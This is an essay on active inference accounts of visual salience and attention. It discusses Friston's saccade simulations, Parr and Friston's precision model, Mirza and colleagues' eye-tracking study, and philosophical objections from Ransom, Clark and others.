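The psychologist Richard Gregory compared perceptions to hypotheses. In 2012, Friston and his colleagues extended the comparison by treating saccades as experiments that test those hypotheses. In *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* (Friston, 2012), the agent has a prior belief that it will sample the world in a way that leaves little uncertainty. This belief produces a prediction about where the agent's eyes will point, and reflexes in the eye muscles make the prediction true, as arm reflexes do for predictions about the arm. The *salience* of a place is how confident the agent would be about what it is looking at if it looked there next.

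To calculate this, the agent needs a model of what it would see if it looked elsewhere, so it has some counterfactual depth. Friston says such a model implies a "sense of agency", but that term is too strong for a model that just includes the direction of the agent's gaze.

In Friston's simulation, the agent looked at a picture of a face through a small window that moved with its eyes. Its three hypotheses were that the face was upright, upside down or rotated. It gathered evidence for about a fifth of a second, moved its eyes to the most salient place, and did this eight times. The face was upright, and the agent's confidence in that hypothesis rose during the first look and again after most of the eye movements. Its confidence dipped while its eyes were moving, because it was less sure then of what it would see.

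The agent computed a new salience map before each saccade. Places it had just looked at were less salient on the next map, but Friston had built this into the agent's prior beliefs to match people's tendency not to look straight back at the same spot. A simpler example shows how much of this effect would appear without being built in.

Suppose an agent thinks a face is equally likely to be upright or upside down, so it starts with 0.69 nats of uncertainty. If it looked at one particular place, it would see eyes with probability 0.9 for an upright face and 0.1 for an upside-down one. Whatever it sees there, it will end up 90% sure of one orientation. That leaves 0.33 nats, so looking there reduces its uncertainty by 0.37 nats. Looking at a patch of cheek that appears the same either way up would not reduce its uncertainty at all.

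| What the agent has seen at the first place | Confidence that the face is upright | Value of the next look there |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.37 |
| Eyes, once | 90% | 0.15 |
| Eyes, twice | 99% | 0.02 |

The place loses salience once the agent has looked at it, without any rule against looking back. How quickly this happens depends on where the agent thinks its errors come from. These figures assume that each look has an independent chance of being misleading, as it might in poor light. If the agent is unsure only because some people wear sunglasses, a second look will show the same sunglasses and add no information.

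According to Friston, an agent should look wherever it can confirm its predictions most precisely. The calculation doesn't favour the hypothesis the agent already prefers, although this description sounds biased towards it. An agent that only wanted its predictions to come true could stare at the cheek of a face, where it already knows what it will see.

### Salience, contrast and attention

Many models of vision compute salience from image features such as colour, brightness, orientation and motion. On these models, a red coat in a grey crowd is salient to everybody. By contrast, Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, stress that salience in active inference is a property of a policy, not of a stimulus. The red coat is worth looking at if it might be a friend's, and much less so once the viewer has seen a stranger's face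 above it.

Salience also differs from unpredictability. Nobody can predict the next pattern of dots on a television screen full of static, but seeing it tells the viewer almost nothing about the world. According to Mirza and colleagues, Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi found that unpredictable parts of a scene attract people's gaze, but that the parts that would most change a viewer's beliefs attract it more strongly. Itti and Baldi calculated this change in belief from simple visual features, whereas active inference applies the same measure to beliefs about hidden states, such as which way up a face is.

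Psychologists use "attention" both for looking at something and for giving weight to what one already sees, which causes more confusion. In *Working memory, attention, and salience in active inference*, Parr and Friston (2017) separate the two by using "attention" for the precision an agent assigns to incoming evidence and "salience" for the value of an action that would bring in new evidence.

In one of Parr and Friston's simulations, an agent remembers a bar at one angle and then briefly sees a bar turned by 90 degrees. The agent changes its belief about the angle if it treats its senses as precise, but keeps its old belief if it treats them as noisy. It doesn't move in either case, so only attention, in Parr and Friston's sense, has changed.

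Another simulation is about salience. The agent has to tell three scenes apart by looking at one quadrant at a time. The top right quadrant is different in every scene, the bottom right quadrant identifies only one of them, and the bottom left quadrant is always the same. If the three scenes are equally likely and the agent chooses among these quadrants by softmax, the precision $\gamma$ of its beliefs about policies has a large effect:

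| Quadrant | Value of looking (nats) | Probability at $\gamma=4$ | Probability at $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Bottom right | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Parr and Friston's agent followed this pattern. With high precision, it never needed more than two looks. With less, it sometimes tried the bottom right first and had to look again, and with the lowest precision it looked at the useless quadrant. Because the theory links $\gamma$ to dopamine, Parr and Friston predict that people with Parkinson's disease would have a different $\gamma$ on and off their medication, which an eye-tracking study could test.

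Attention and salience affect each other, because a look is worth more if the evidence it brings is precise. The centre of the retina sees far more sharply than the edge. Suppose the agent, looking from the corner of its eye, would seem to see eyes with a probability of 0.6 if the face is upright and 0.4 if it is upside down. This glimpse is worth only 0.02 nats, compared with 0.37 for looking directly. Blur also makes a look less informative. *Deep Active Inference and Scene Construction* simulates agents that have to work out a scene from blurry pictures, and notes that prior knowledge can partly make up for what each picture doesn't show.

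### Two films in the same place

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has argued that attention is nothing but the adjustment of precision. Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017), in *Attention in the predictive mind*, object that this leaves out some voluntary attention. Their main example is a 1975 experiment in which Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen used half-silvered mirrors to superimpose two films, one of a hand-clapping game and one of a ball game. Viewers could easily follow either game while ignoring the other, and could switch whenever they liked.

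The size of the prediction errors doesn't explain what a viewer attends to. A viewer who is following the clapping expects to see hands, so most of the errors come from the ball game. If attention went to the largest errors, it would keep jumping to the ball game, which the viewer is trying to ignore. But if it went to the smallest, a sudden bang would never attract it.

Precision can explain why the bang draws attention, since strong signals usually contain little noise. It can also explain why people look where someone points, because they have learned that they usually get clear information there. But the two films are equally clear, and the viewer has no reason to expect that either is about to become clearer. Ransom and colleagues conclude that tracking how precise things are in the world can't produce the signal that switches the viewer's attention.

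Hohwy treats attending as an internal action that increases the gain on some signals. Ransom and colleagues compare this with turning on a torch, which makes a visual signal more precise. The viewer does nothing like that to the films. An internal action could still cause the switch, but we would then need to know why the viewer increased the gain on one film and not the other. A map of salient places can't explain this, because both films are in the same place.

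In *Predictions precision and agentive attention*, Clark replied by looking for changing beliefs, rather than desires, behind the switch. One such belief might be about what the task is. Suppose an experimenter asks the viewer to count the throws. Only the ball game is then informative about the answer. If a shift of attention counts as a policy, following the ball game has more epistemic value, so the viewer has a reason to switch that doesn't depend on how clear either film is.

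I think this is a good answer for viewers who have a question to settle. It means that attention sometimes depends on the value of information as well as on precision, so Hohwy's "nothing but" is too strong. But the answer doesn't cover a viewer who switches films because clapping is dull. That viewer may learn just as much from either film, and the obvious explanation is that they prefer ball games. Even the viewer who is counting throws has to want to do what the experimenter asked or, as Clark would presumably say, expect to do it.

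### The evidence from eye movements

Mirza and colleagues tested whether people look for information, using a task based on a simulation in *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* (Mirza, Adams and colleagues, 2016). A screen showed four squares, and each revealed its contents only when the participant looked at it. One contained a bird. In a "flee" scene a cat was beside the bird, in a "feed" scene a seed was beside it, and in a "wait" scene the seed was diagonally opposite. The scenes could appear flipped. Participants looked at as many squares as they wanted and then named the scene.

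The 22 participants each completed five blocks of 100 trials. They earned two points for a correct answer and lost four for a wrong one. They also lost a quarter of a point for the first square they looked at, half a point for the second, and so on. Mirza and colleagues fitted two models to each person's eye movements, one with epistemic value and one with only the preferences for being correct and quick. The model with epistemic value did better for every participant. Its log evidence was higher by about 888 in total, or 40 per person.

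That is a large difference, but the rival model was weak. Both models planned only one move ahead, so the one without epistemic value had no reason to prefer an informative square. As in the T-maze, a reward maximiser that planned further ahead would have one. Suppose a participant has found the bird and considers the three scenes equally likely:

| Next step | Average points from here on |
|---|---|
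| Guess now | −2 |
| Look at the square beside the bird, then answer | 1.5 |

The square beside the bird is the best one to look at, so someone who cared only about points would look there, and so would someone who was curious. The experiment is good evidence that people use what they have seen to choose where to look next. It doesn't show that they value the information for its own sake, or that expected free energy is the right measure of how much they value it.

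Many people also searched by habit. The most common habits were going from left to right, as in reading, which fitted 47% of searches, and going clockwise, which fitted 42%. Some short searches fitted both. Mirza and colleagues had to add such fixed routes to their model to explain the data. They point out that a habit and an efficient search sometimes produce the same eye movements. For example, someone who searches from left to right and finds the bird in the top left square will look at the informative square next anyway. People who relied less on habits were more accurate and needed fewer looks, as one would expect if the habits interfered with a better method.

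As Mirza and colleagues say, a larger grid would separate the two more clearly. It could also include striking pictures that give no information about the scene, which this grid lacked. A better test would add squares that are informative about something that earns the participant no points, since only a curious person would give up points to look at them.

*Action perception as hypothesis testing* (2017) applies the same idea to watching somebody reach for an object. The viewer doesn't know whether the person is reaching for something big or small. The shape of the hand gives a clue, because people adjust their grip on the way. The viewer's model predicts how the hand will look in each case, and the most salient place to look is the one that would best distinguish the two goals at that moment. The simulation reproduced key findings from earlier studies of human eye movements. This is encouraging,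 although the modellers were aiming at existing results.

*Dynamic Causal Modelling of Active Vision* looks for evidence that the brain models "what I would see if I looked there" by examining how brain areas' influence on each other changes as people make a series of eye movements. Such a model would be evidence for counterfactual depth in people that eye movements alone can't provide. But the study treats it as established that people explore actively, so it doesn't test active inference against a rival account of why they do.

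More recent work supports the general idea that uncertainty guides the eyes, but the uncertainty is often of a different kind. *A robotics-inspired scanpath model reveals the importance of uncertainty* (2025) models how people look at moving scenes. Its uncertainty is about whether there is a boundary between two objects and exactly where it lies, not about what the objects are. A car moving at the edge of vision typically raises this uncertainty even if the viewer knows that it is a car. Friston's agent, by contrast, could see the picture but didn't know which way up the face was. A model can therefore predict gaze well from uncertainty without supporting Friston's version of salience.

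Zimmermann and Pomè also compare saccades to experiments, but in a different sense. When a saccade lands slightly off target, the error shifts where the person later sees things, so each saccade tests and recalibrates the brain's sense of space. This happens wherever the eyes go, so it doesn't require the brain to choose the most informative place to look. Their review supports the claim that people learn from moving their eyes, which is weaker than the claim that they move them in order to learn.

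### Which questions matter

The salience of a place depends on which hypotheses the agent is considering. Friston gave his agent three hypotheses about how a face was turned, so it looked for clues to the face's orientation. Suppose instead that the agent knows the face is upright and wonders whether the person is pleased or angry. If the corners of the mouth turn up with a probability of 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, looking at the mouth provides an average of 0.37 nats of information. Looking at the eyes provides none if they look the same in both moods. Salience therefore depends on the modeller's choice of hypotheses, even when the picture stays the same.

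If we avoid this choice by having the agent seek information about everything, it may look at something trivial instead of a danger. For example, a pedestrian has time for one look before crossing the road. A look down the road would show whether a car is coming, which has a 1% chance. A look at a parked car would show whether its number plate ends in an odd or an even digit. The first look gives an expected 0.06 nats of information and the second 0.69, so an agent that only wanted information would read the number plate.

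Preferences can correct this if the agent can plan to cross only when the road is clear. Looking down the road then replaces a 1% chance of being hit with a 1% chance of having to wait. If the agent reads the number plate instead, it still finds out about the car, by stepping in front of it. Reading the plate therefore keeps its whole advantage of 0.69 nats. For the agent to check the road, its preferences have to outweigh that:

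$$0.01\,\ln\frac{C(\text{waiting})}{C(\text{being hit})}>\ln 2$$

The agent's preference for waiting over being hit must therefore be stronger than $2^{100}$ to one, or about $10^{30}$ to one. A modeller can put a number like that into C, or can leave number plates out of the model, which is closer to how pedestrians think. Either way, the information gain doesn't explain why the road matters, because the first solution relies on a preference and the second on somebody's judgement about what is relevant to crossing a road.

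Parr and Friston obscure this difficulty by using "salience" sometimes for the whole of expected free energy and sometimes only for the epistemic part. The road is salient in the wide sense because the agent strongly prefers not to be hit, but it is hardly salient in the narrow sense. They suggest that information dominates at the level that controls the eyes, while preferences belong to higher levels. That could work if the higher level sets the question for the lower one, such as whether the road is clear. Seeking information would then be enough to direct the eyes to the right place, but the choice of question would still depend on the preferences in C.

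Critics of the precision account of attention reach a similar conclusion. Ransom and Fazelpour's *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention* lists emotionally charged objects and situations where a mistake would be serious among the cases the account misses. A snake and a stick may give equally precise signals, but people have more reason to watch the snake. Ransom and Fazelpour think the theory has to add the agent's preferences and the consequences of error. *The Many Faces of Attention* suggests that intellectual attention, such as concentrating on an argument, may also be a problem. Models that score policies are better placed here than Hohwy's account because they already contain preferences.

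Friston and colleagues go further in their paper on value. They claim that people are reading the paper because they believe it will reduce their uncertainty about what comes next, and that it would be hard to specify a reward that explains their reading. But an old telephone directory would settle thousands of facts these readers are uncertain about, and they don't read it. Uncertainty about the paper explains why they move on to the next line instead of rereading the last one, but it doesn't by itself explain why they chose the paper. They may have chosen it because they care about the brain or have an exam.

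Psychiatry uses "salience" in the sense of importance. Shitij Kapur proposed in 2003 that in psychosis ordinary things take on undue significance. Mirza and colleagues infer that people with schizophrenia might look at things that have no epistemic value, and hope to test this with their task. That result would be useful, but a person can stare at a lamp post without thinking it means anything, or be convinced it carries a message for them and refuse to look at it. The experimenters would need to ask participants how important each thing seemed, as well as record where they looked.
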